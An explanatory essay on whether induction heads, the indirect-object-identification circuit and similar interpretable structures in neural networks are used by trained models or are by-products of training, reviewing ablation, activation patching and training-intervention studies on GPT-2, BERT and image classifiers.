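# Whether induction heads and the indirect-object-identification circuit cause model performance or are by-products of training

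## What a circuit is, and what it would mean for one to matter

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. In language models, much of this work has been a search for circuits, which are small sets of internal components that seem to carry out a recognisable procedure, such as repeating a phrase from earlier in the text. The standard examples are induction heads and the indirect-object-identification (IOI) circuit. Some researchers doubt that models depend on such structures and suspect that they may be by-products of training. Researchers disagree partly about the evidence and partly because "depend" can mean several different things.

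### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares these predictions with real text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that define it, to lower the loss. The loss at one position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For example, the loss is 0.69 if *p* is one half and 3.0 if *p* is one in twenty.

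A language model first computes logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one, so the difference between two logits determines the odds between the two tokens. If "Mary" scores 4 higher than "John", the model makes "Mary" about 55 times as likely. Researchers who study a choice between two answers therefore often report the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured an average logit difference of 3.56 on their IOI sentences in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

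GPT-2 small is a transformer, like most current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns weights to the tokens up to and including the current one, takes a weighted mix of the information at their positions, and writes the result to the current position. An MLP transforms the information at each position separately.

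None of these components overwrites the vector it reads. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, each one adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. At any position, the vector that comes out of the last layer is

```
the token's starting vector
  + the outputs of all attention heads at that position
  + the outputs of all MLP layers at that position
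```

and a final matrix converts this total into logits. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can take out one term, or put another in its place, and let the rest of the model run. The terms are not independent, though. A later head reads the running total, including whatever earlier heads wrote, so a change to one term can change many of the terms after it. Most of the trouble in interpreting circuit experiments starts here.

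### Circuits

Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads, the edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another, and a circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require only that the parts of a circuit jointly contribute to the behaviour. Calling a circuit "responsible" assumes what the sceptics dispute, so it is safer to read "circuit" as a subset of components and connections that someone claims carries out a behaviour. The subset need not be the smallest one that would do so, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that researchers typically don't claim it is.

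An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. If a text has already mentioned Marie Curie, for example, the head raises the score of "Curie" after a second "Marie". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that these heads might account for most of large models' ability to improve at a task from material in the prompt.

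GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues attribute this to a set of 26 attention heads, the IOI circuit. Roughly, some of the heads detect which name occurs twice, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

### Removing parts and swapping them

The basic experiment is ablation. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces one component's output with another value, lets all later components compute from the altered total, and compares the final output with the intact model's. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares ablation to lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from the deficit that follows damage to it.

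Ablating a component means replacing its output, usually in one of three ways. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of reference prompts, and resample ablation with the component's output on one other prompt.

Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They suggested this was because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a component's average output as a fixed offset. They instead replaced outputs with their means over prompts that used the same sentence templates but three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer. After this replacement, the output of a head that normally outputs the right name still indicates that a name belongs there, but not which name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) notes more generally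 that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts, so they do not remove everything a head contributes.

An average of many outputs may be a value that the component never produces on any real prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that zeros and means both push a model too far from activations it could actually have. Resampling instead uses a value that the component produced on another prompt, though that value may conflict with what the rest of the model has computed from the current prompt.

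Resample ablation is one direction of a more general technique, activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda set it out roughly as follows:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations, the values that its components produce.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
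4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for the other components.

The two prompts share a language, a sentence form and a question about location, so the swap changes none of these. Only components that handle the landmark's identity should show an effect.

The two prompts are often a clean one, which has a right answer, and a corrupted one, which lacks it. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests which components are necessary to maintain the behaviour. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests which are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can identify different components. Restoring one component does not recover an answer that requires both A and B, and breaking one does not remove an answer that either can produce alone.

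When testing a whole circuit, researchers also choose between ablating the circuit and ablating everything outside it. Barez and colleagues define a score for each. Necessity is 1 minus the ratio of the performance left after ablating the circuit to the full model's performance. Sufficiency is the performance left after ablating everything outside the circuit, divided by the full model's performance. If the intact logit difference is 4 and either ablation reduces it to 3, sufficiency is 0.75 and necessity is 0.25, because the circuit and the rest of the model can each produce most of the full performance alone. Faithfulness, the usual measure of a circuit's quality, measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model when everything else is ablated, so a circuit can score high even if the model barely needs it.

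The numbers also depend on choices that vary between studies. Miller and colleagues list six, including the replacement value, the token positions and whether to cut whole components or single connections. No two of the seven published studies they compared matched on all six.

### In use, irreplaceable, needed for learning

A component is in use if the finished model's output depends on it for the inputs in question. It is irreplaceable if no other part of the finished model takes over its function when it is removed. It was needed for learning if the capability would not have developed, or would have developed worse, if something had prevented the component from forming during training. It is epiphenomenal if training produced it but it contributes nothing to the performance people attribute to it.

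These are easy to confuse because ablation looks like a test of all of them. A component can be in use without being irreplaceable. Wang and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 small, where some heads normally copy the right name to the output and others start doing so when those heads are missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) states the natural expectation that ablating a component important for an input will degrade performance on it, and remarks that this seems a reasonable definition of importance. That definition requires a component to be both in use and irreplaceable.

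The fact that a model uses a circuit also does not imply that it needed the circuit to learn. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes transformers with a built-in copying head. On a test with repeated random text, they predict the repeated half almost perfectly with far fewer induction heads than ordinary models, 4 rather than 13 to 15 at a sequence length of 128 tokens. So ordinary models may well copy using their many induction heads, while a model with another way to copy can do so with only a few. The result does not show that copying can develop without any copying mechanism, since the designers supplied one.

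The reverse combination is a structure that training needed but the finished model does not use. Naomi Saphra, who studies how models change during training, discussed such cases in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). Under one theory she mentions, networks memorise their inputs early on and compress them later, so the early memories are essential to reaching the final model but of little use in it. Saphra also distinguishes two biological comparisons. The human tailbone is vestigial, meaning it once had a function and lost it, while she treats junk DNA as a side effect that does not influence the organism's traits. Neither kind of component contributes to the finished model's performance, but a vestigial one was useful earlier in training.

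Finding a circuit in a model does not establish whether the model's performance depends on it. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed short repeated snippets into the training text of models with up to a billion weights, which increased induction-head activity. They then ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. Performance fell most, in relative terms, in the models trained only on natural text. In their terms, the snippets elicited the mechanism without making it load-bearing.

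Ablating a finished model cannot settle the claim about learning either. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that switching off a unit shows the effect of its absence in a network trained with that unit present. Testing whether the network had to learn the structure requires changing the training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training models with much of the incentive to copy removed.

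### Mattering for what

For each of these claims, we also have to say what the circuit matters for. It could be one family of prompts, few-shot accuracy (the share of correct answers after a handful of worked examples in the prompt) or the model's overall loss, and the answer can differ between them.

Olsson and colleagues point out that researchers use "in-context learning" to mean either few-shot performance on particular tasks or the tendency for tokens late in a text to be easier to predict than tokens near its start. Olsson and colleagues measured the second as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. A head that only copies will make late tokens easier to predict wherever names and phrases recur. It will help much less with a few-shot prompt that pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing and then gives Egypt, because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt.

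The IOI circuit raises the opposite problem. Suppose that one token in 100,000 sits at the end of an IOI sentence, and that ablating the circuit adds 3 to the loss there and changes nothing elsewhere. The average loss would rise by only 0.00003, too little to notice, even though the circuit might be indispensable for IOI sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly warn that a patching result holds for the prompts in the experiment and does not support claims about others.

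### Four tiny models

This example uses invented numbers to show what ablations can and cannot distinguish. Four models each have three components, A, B and C, and a later part that combines their outputs into a logit difference. All four score 4 on ordinary prompts and 0 on reference prompts that have no right answer. Every component outputs 1 on ordinary prompts and 0 on reference prompts, with one exception in model 4.

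- In model 1 the score is 4 × A. A is the only path to the answer.
- In model 2 the score is 4 × the larger of A and B. Either one is enough.
- In model 3 the score is 4 × C. A detects the answer as well as it does in model 1, but the later part ignores it.
- In model 4 the score is 4 × A × C, and A outputs 1 on every prompt whatever it contains. A carries no information, but the later part took shape in training around that constant 1.

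| Model | Intact | A zeroed | A and B zeroed | A set to its reference mean | A's clean output put into a reference run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A is the only path | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. A or B suffices | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3. A has no effect | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4. A is a constant | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A researcher who only zeroes A gets 0, 4, 4 and 0 for models 1 to 4. They can't distinguish model 2, where A is in use but replaceable, from model 3, where A is epiphenomenal. They also can't distinguish model 1, where everything runs through A, from model 4, where A passes no information to the rest of the model.

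Zeroing B alone leaves all four scores at 4, so single ablations of A and B cannot distinguish models 2 and 3. Zeroing both can, because the score falls to 0 in model 2 and stays at 4 in model 3. But if B rather than C carried the answer in model 3, zeroing both would give 0 there too. It is therefore safer to compare zeroing B alone with zeroing both. In model 2, zeroing A as well as B lowers the score from 4 to 0, while in the altered model 3 zeroing B alone already gives 0.

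The replacement value matters for models 1 and 4. The mean of A over the reference prompts is 0 in model 1 and 1 in model 4, so mean ablation destroys the answer in model 1 but leaves it unchanged in model 4. In model 4, a fixed number would work as well as A, which is not what people mean when they say a circuit performs a task. One could still say that model 4 uses A, since the output changes without it, but that is partly a question of wording.

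Restoring A by patching (last column) gives 4 for the two models where A carries the answer and 0 for the other two. Combined with the results of zeroing A, this distinguishes all four models. In a fifth model that needed both A and B to produce the answer, restoring A alone would have no effect, so this test would miss A's role.

Model 4 is less contrived than it looks. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra makes the same objection to ablation studies: shutting off a neuron may ruin performance on a task only because the neuron interacts strongly with the rest of the model. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to measure how much of the damage comes from such interactions. They distinguish deletion, the loss of information that later parts used, from spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads those parts or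 puts them in a state that did not occur in training. Their method replaces a component's output with whichever constant does the least damage, and they attribute any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation to spoofing. For the median component on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, this constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. These figures show that mean ablation, which separates models 1 and 4 perfectly in the table, is much less precise in a real network. However, most of the components measured lie outside the 26-head circuit, so the figures do not show that the circuit's own heads resemble A in model 4.

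None of the table's columns measures learning. If model 1 were retrained without A, it might route the answer through B and perform just as well, or it might never learn the task. The zeros in model 1's row are consistent with either outcome.

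## Selective neurons and syntactic attention heads: where the by-product argument comes from

Naomi Saphra based her argument mainly on structures simpler than circuits. Her two main examples are neurons in image classifiers that respond to one class of picture, and attention heads in the language model BERT that follow the grammar of a sentence. Both looked useful in finished networks. Researchers then changed the training to test whether networks needed them, and got different results for the neurons than for the attention heads.

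### Saphra's argument

In her essay for The Gradient, Saphra uses the name "interpretability creationism" for explaining a model from its final state alone, without regard to how training produced it. Together with what she has written and said since, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training leaves behind structure that the finished model does not use.
2. A structure that people can recognise and describe may be a leftover of this kind.
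3. Ablating part of a finished model does not always reveal whether that part is a leftover.
4. So researchers who want to know what a structure does for a model should also study how it arose.

Saphra notes that language models at first behave much like n-gram models, which predict a word from the few before it, and later show more linguistic patterns. A structure that served the early stage could survive as a vestige after a better one has developed. Saphra also takes from evolution two other ways structures can be related. One structure may depend on another having come first, as a complex eye depends on earlier light sensing. Two structures may also compete, as when an animal with a strong sense of smell relies less on vision and loses visual acuity.

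Saphra argues that researchers may mistake a leftover for a working part because people like causal stories, and she compares some explanations of language models to "How the Leopard Got His Spots". Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), including Saphra, add in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that a structure has to be fairly simple for people to interpret it, and that networks tend to learn simple functions first. If so, the structures that researchers can recognise will tend to date from early in training, which is also when vestiges form. This makes the by-product argument more plausible, but plenty of what a network learns early could still be useful at the end of training.

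Of these claims, the one about ablation matters most for circuits, since most of the evidence for them comes from experiments on finished models. Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* describes a head that was useful early in training but that the model no longer relies on. By then the head has become entangled with other components that generate and cancel noise, so removing it breaks the network.

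For example, suppose that head A no longer helps with anything but still adds 5 to some number in the residual stream, and that head B has learned to subtract 5 from it, so the two cancel out. If a researcher removes only A, later layers receive −5 instead of the usual 0, and they may fail. Removing both heads would do no harm. Resampling does not necessarily solve the problem either. If A's output varies from prompt to prompt and B's varies to cancel it, a value of A taken from another prompt will not match what B subtracts.

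Ablation can also make a structure look unimportant when training needed it. Saphra's analogy is webbing, which evolves for gliding before an organism can develop wings.

These premises show that a structure that looks important could be a by-product, but not that any particular structure is one, or how often this happens. Saphra acknowledges in The Gradient that "Causal claims require interventions!" and that claims based on watching training may also need experimental confirmation. She accepts that a finished model is enough to support simple claims, such as that a neuron activates in the presence of some property or that some information remains accessible inside the model, and she says she has published analyses of finished models herself. She proposes applying the same analysis to several checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, to see whether the explanation still makes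 sense.

### Observing, correlating and intervening

The prinia is an African bird whose eggs carry markings unique to each mother. Early European naturalists took the markings for camouflage. Charles Swynnerton proposed instead that they let a prinia tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. Saphra uses the evidence for Swynnerton's explanation to sort the evidence that interpretability researchers could collect. It can be observational, correlational or causal, and each sort can come from finished models or from the course of training. Applied to a structure and the ability that people credit it with, this gives six cases:

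| Evidence | In finished models | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | A model has the structure and the ability | The structure appears, and the ability follows |
| Correlational | Models with more of the structure have more of the ability | Runs that form the structure sooner gain the ability sooner |
| Causal | Ablating the structure removes the ability | Preventing the structure prevents the ability |

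The camouflage theory had evidence only in the top left cell. For Swynnerton's theory, ornithologists found that the cuckoo finch's favourite hosts lay eggs with more individual markings than those of other nesting birds (a correlation). They also found that the markings are more elaborate on continents where this kind of parasitism is older (roughly, an observation of development). When a host species spreads to an island without brood parasites, its eggs gradually lose their intricate markings, which is close to an intervention on development.

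Correlational evidence is unusually easy to get from neural networks, because a researcher can train the same network many times with different random seeds. The seeds set the initial weights and the order of the data, so the runs differ only by chance. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that a correlation across such runs supports a much stronger claim than one finished model can. But the correlation still doesn't show whether a component promotes or suppresses the behavior it predicts. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), another paper Saphra co-wrote, found attention patterns that predicted which rule a model would follow even in cases where ablations showed that the patterns suppressed that rule.

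Saphra treats interventions on training as stronger evidence than ablations. This is true for testing whether a network needed a structure to learn, but less clearly true for testing whether the finished model uses it. The two experiments can give different answers and both be right, and this probably happens in image classifiers.

### Neurons that respond to one class

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat or truck. Some of its neurons respond much more strongly to one class than to the others. A natural hypothesis is that the classifier relies on its cat-selective neurons to recognise cats.

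Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this with a selectivity index:

```
selectivity = (m_top − m_rest) / (m_top + m_rest)
```

Here m_top is the neuron's average activation on the class it responds to most, and m_rest is its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. One that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

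They measured selectivity in three networks: a small one with two hidden layers trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small colour pictures in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer residual network trained on pictures in a thousand classes (ImageNet). They then set one neuron at a time to zero and measured the damage. In the convolutional networks, a "neuron" means a feature map, one pattern detector applied across the whole picture. If selective neurons do the recognising, removing them should do the most damage. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage, an effect that came mostly from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective neurons did no more damage than removing others.

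Morcos and colleagues warned that methods that explain networks through highly selective neurons may be misleading. But they measured how much removing neurons hurt performance across all classes together, and a neuron selective for cats would probably matter mainly for recognizing cats.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing single neurons affected accuracy on each class. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, they removed a neuron that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. A 23-point fall on one of 365 classes lowers the average by only about 0.06 points. More than half of the neurons in the network's last convolutional layer each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10% when removed.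 A neuron's selectivity predicted its effect on overall accuracy poorly but its largest effect on any one class well.

So the network uses at least some selective neurons, if damage to the matching classes is a fair sign of use. Saphra's point about entanglement applies here too, but it doesn't easily explain the pattern. If removing a neuron that responds to beds merely broke the network, there would be no obvious reason for the damage to be concentrated in bedrooms and hostels.

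None of this shows that a network needs to learn selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, put that to the test by adding a term to the loss:

```
loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity
```

When α is 0, training is normal. A negative α penalises selectivity, so training reduces it in every layer except the output layer, which must be selective to classify images. A positive α rewards selectivity. They ran each setting with 20 random seeds on the residual networks ResNet18 and ResNet20, and on a version of VGG16, an older convolutional design. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

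| Network and dataset | Reduction in mean selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | no detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of about 2.5 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of about 20 | fell by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 5 | fell by 0.5% |
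| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 10 | fell by about 1% |

Rewarding selectivity in ResNet18 lowered accuracy even at the smallest reward tested. At α = 5, accuracy had fallen to about 25%.

A network could avoid the penalty and still detect cats by spreading the detector over several neurons, none of them selective alone. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the weighted combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. A stronger penalty made even the best combinations less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed. The penalty therefore removed much of the selectivity from the earlier layers, but in the last two some of it may only have moved from single neurons to combinations of neurons.

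Saphra cites this kind of result in her interview with Quanta Magazine, saying that performance improves if one prevents highly selective neurons from developing. Performance did improve in ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet. In the two networks trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity did not improve performance, and reducing it far enough made performance slightly worse. It is safer to conclude that these networks learned considerably more selectivity than good performance required.

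She also suggests that selectivity might be vestigial. If so, it must once have been useful, and penalising it throughout training doesn't test that. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity while training ResNet-50, a larger residual network, on the full ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It then fell over the next few epochs and levelled off in the early and middle layers, but stayed high in the last group of layers. In most of the early and middle layers, ablating the selective neurons did more damage in the first epochs than later, but even then it did less damage than ablating random neurons.

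They next penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers, much more strongly than Leavitt and Morcos had usually done. Applying the penalty from the start of training lowered accuracy, which did not recover in 60 epochs. The network did almost as well as normal when the same penalty began at the end of the first epoch or later. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective neurons in these layers are a vestige of a short period when they were necessary.

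"Vestige" fits this pattern well, but "necessary" may be too strong. When the researchers applied the penalty for only the first four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20, although it had missed the early peak in selectivity. A weak penalty from the start made little difference. A very strong extra term in the loss may also disrupt an untrained network for reasons that have little to do with selectivity. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs also hurt performance.

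In the last layers, however, ablating selective neurons did more damage than ablating random ones throughout training, presumably because the network has to output a class soon afterwards. So the by-product argument holds for much of the selectivity in the early and middle layers of these classifiers, but not near the output. Saphra is right that a striking and easily interpreted property of a finished network can be mostly dispensable. But the experiments concern selectivity for whole classes, and a network that has lost most of that may still have neurons for edges, wheels or fur. Morcos and colleagues say they did not measure selectivity for such features.

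### Attention heads that follow grammar

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a masked language model. It is trained to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides, whereas GPT-2 uses only the words that come before. In "the bird builds ugly ___", the words "builds", whose object is missing, and "ugly", which describes that object, help predict the hidden word.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found heads that attend along such grammatical links. Some connect verbs with their direct objects, for example, and others connect nouns with their determiners ("the", "a"). Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, reported evidence that heads like these matter. They took trained translation models and continued training them with a penalty on the number of active heads, which removed the least useful heads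 first. Removing 38 of the 48 heads that read the source sentence in an English–Russian model barely reduced translation quality. The heads with grammatical or positional roles were the last to be removed.

Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they chose the head that best tracks each grammatical relation and counted how often that head picks out the right partner for a word. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one acceptable sentence, such as "These patients do respect themselves", and one unacceptable sentence, such as "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

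Across 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, having more of the structure did not correlate with lower loss or better grammar. This could be a sign that the structure is a by-product, but Saphra points out that chance differences between the runs may be too small to show an effect. If all 25 models have enough of the structure to handle grammar, the remaining differences would not matter, even if the structure is essential.

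Watching the training gave a different impression. Chen and colleagues trained BERT from scratch with three seeds and analysed the first 300,000 steps (weight updates), during which every run stayed numerically stable. About 20,000 steps in, the syntactic attention structure appeared abruptly and the loss began to fall steeply. The grammar scores jumped right after the structure levelled off. This order was the same in all three runs. Graded measures rose just as suddenly, so the jump didn't depend on scoring the tests as right or wrong. The order suggests that the structure contributed to the grammar gains, but a third change in the network could have produced first one and then the other.

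So they intervened, in much the way Leavitt and Morcos had:

```
loss = masked-word loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words
```

A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it. In some runs, λ stayed positive or stayed negative throughout training. In others, the researchers suppressed the structure at first and then set λ to zero. Among these, suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps gave the lowest loss at 100,000 steps. The figures below are averages over three seeds.

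| Training | Loss at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar at 100,000 steps | Grammar at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Structure promoted | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |
| Structure suppressed | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |

Suppressing the structure throughout training made the model's predictions and grammar worse, and the jump in grammar scores never occurred. Promoting it made both the structure and the grammatical ability appear earlier. At 300,000 steps, however, the promoted models had by far the worst loss and scored about the same on grammar as normal ones. As with selectivity, forcing a network to have more of an interpretable property than it would learn on its own did not help.

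Suppressing the structure for 3,000 steps slightly improved loss at 100,000 steps. The improvement was statistically significant but had disappeared by 300,000 steps, so brief suppression helped the model reach the same loss sooner.

### Why suppression both hurt and helped

Chen and colleagues explain the two results by competition between strategies. In the models with permanent suppression, the loss turned downwards at around 6,000 steps, well before the structure appears in normal training, so these models had found another way to improve. They seem to have used words from all over the passage, with less regard to grammar or closeness. Their predictions improved first where they had a long stretch of context, and their attention was less concentrated on neighbouring words. This strategy can help a model predict "nests" in a passage about birds, but it is much less useful for choosing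 between "themselves" and "himself", which depends on finding the one noun that the pronoun refers to.

In normal training, the grammatical heads seem to interfere with this other strategy. Suppressing them for 3,000 steps lets the model learn some associations between words faster than it otherwise would. When the penalty ends, the structure forms sooner and more sharply than usual. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the associations provide a better basis for it.

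The result depends on when the suppression ends. After longer suppression the structure came back late and weakly, and with still longer suppression it did not come back at all. Models did worst on every measure if the penalty ended while the alternative strategy was taking hold, around step 6,000. Once a model relies fully on the alternative, it apparently can't switch. The two findings are therefore compatible. BERT needs the structure to get good at grammar, but not in the first few thousand steps, when it learns slightly faster without it.

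This is good evidence that the structure was needed for learning, with some reservations. Each setting had only three runs. At 300,000 steps, the grammar scores varied a lot between runs, with standard errors of 5 points for both the normal and the suppressed models, though the gap at 100,000 steps was statistically significant. The suppressed models also did better than guessing, at 62% or 67%, so some grammatical ability develops without the structure. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks for which the researchers trained the models further, the suppressed models had nearly caught up by 300,000 steps, scoring 73% against the normal models' 74%.

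It is also unclear what the penalty removed. Grammatically linked words are often next to each other and tend to be informative about each other, whatever the reason. A model penalised for attending to them may do badly on grammar because it has trouble using the relevant words at all, whether or not it has specialised heads. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the intervention may act through something closely associated with the structure. Their best reply is that whenever they made the structure appear earlier or later, the jump in grammatical performance still came after it.

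This result confirms Saphra's complaint that studies of finished models had not settled the matter. It also gives a clear case of competition between structures and shows that an interpretable structure can slow a model down if it forms too early. But it is at best partial support for the by-product claim, because preventing BERT's grammatical heads did lasting harm to the model, which means they are not a side effect of training.

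BERT may still need these heads to acquire grammar but later come to rely on something else, which would make them vestigial. Chen and colleagues switched the penalty off partway through training. Testing whether the heads are vestigial would require switching it on after the model has learned grammar, as Ranadive and colleagues did for selective neurons. If the model then lost the heads but kept its grammatical ability, the finished model would not need them.

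The argument from these two cases carries over only in part to induction heads and the IOI circuit. Selectivity describes what a neuron responds to, and syntactic attention describes where a head looks. Neither description includes an effect on the output, so it was always a large step to conclude that the network works by these features. The usual account of an induction head includes what it does to the prediction, and Wang and colleagues identified the IOI heads largely by intervening on them. Saphra's warning about mistaking a recognisable pattern for a function therefore applies less to them. Her doubts about ablation still apply in full, as does the question of whether a model had to learn the circuit. Şahin and colleagues approached that question for copying by changing the training text.

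## Induction heads and the copying of repeated text

Most text is repetitive. *Copy-Paste Language Models* reports that about 60% of tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of training text, have appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token context. A model that can reuse earlier text therefore has many chances to lower its loss. Induction heads are the best-studied explanation of how models do this.

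### How two heads copy a token

Suppose a model splits the surname "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mrs Durs". After the second "urs", the model should predict "ley".

An attention head decides where to attend by comparing vectors. It computes a query from the current position and a key from each position so far, and gives most of its attention to the positions whose keys best match the query. In two-layer models without MLPs, Olsson and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, describe two heads that combine as follows:

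1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at the first "ley" now records that "urs" came just before.
2. An induction head in the second layer computes its keys from this record. At the second "urs" its query represents "urs", which matches the key at the first "ley".
3. The induction head copies the identity of "ley" to the current position and so raises the logit of "ley".

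This mechanism works for any tokens, so it can continue strings that never occurred in training. It needs two layers because the key at "ley" in the first layer reflects only "ley" itself, which means no head there can find "ley" based on which token came before it.

GPT-2 may do this differently. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an early head attends from the second "urs" back to the first and copies its position. The induction head then attends one place after that position. "Induction head" therefore names a behaviour, and two heads that share the name may work by different mechanisms.

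### Measuring induction

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties, which they measure on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, only the first half of the sequence helps to predict the second.

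For a sequence of L random tokens that appears twice, the prefix-matching score is

```
score = (1/L) × sum of A(L + t, t + 1), for t = 1 to L
```

where A(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head gives to position j when the model is at position i. Take the sequence "fig 7 blue moth fig 7 blue moth", with L = 4. The second "7" is at position 6, and the head should attend to the first "blue", at position 3. If the head gives the right tokens 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6 of its attention at the four positions, it scores 0.8. *Copy-Paste Language Models* counts any head above 0.3 as an induction head.

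This score measures only the first property. One head in Olsson and colleagues' largest model scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, and it turned out to help with translation. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified heads by their effects instead. It patched each head's output from a prompt with a repeated sequence into a prompt without one, and measured how much the probability of the right token increased. In the language model Llama-2-7B, this increase had a correlation of 0.63 with a version of the prefix-matching score. Attention is a fair guide to which heads copy, but some heads that attend to the right place contribute little to copying.

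### Six arguments about in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads go well beyond copying and account for most in-context learning. To test this, they tracked the token-loss difference (the drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th) in 34 models. The small models had one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without ("attention-only"), and the large ones had up to 40 layers and 13 billion weights. The table gives their ratings of how well six arguments support the claim about *most* in-context learning.

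| Argument | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form when in-context learning jumps | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
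| Some induction heads also do more abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility |
| The weights reveal how induction heads work | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones in these measurements | – | – | Analogy |

They rated some of the evidence higher for the weaker claim that induction heads make at least some contribution. For this claim, they rated ablation as strong evidence in both kinds of small model, and they also rated the analysis of the mechanism as strong.

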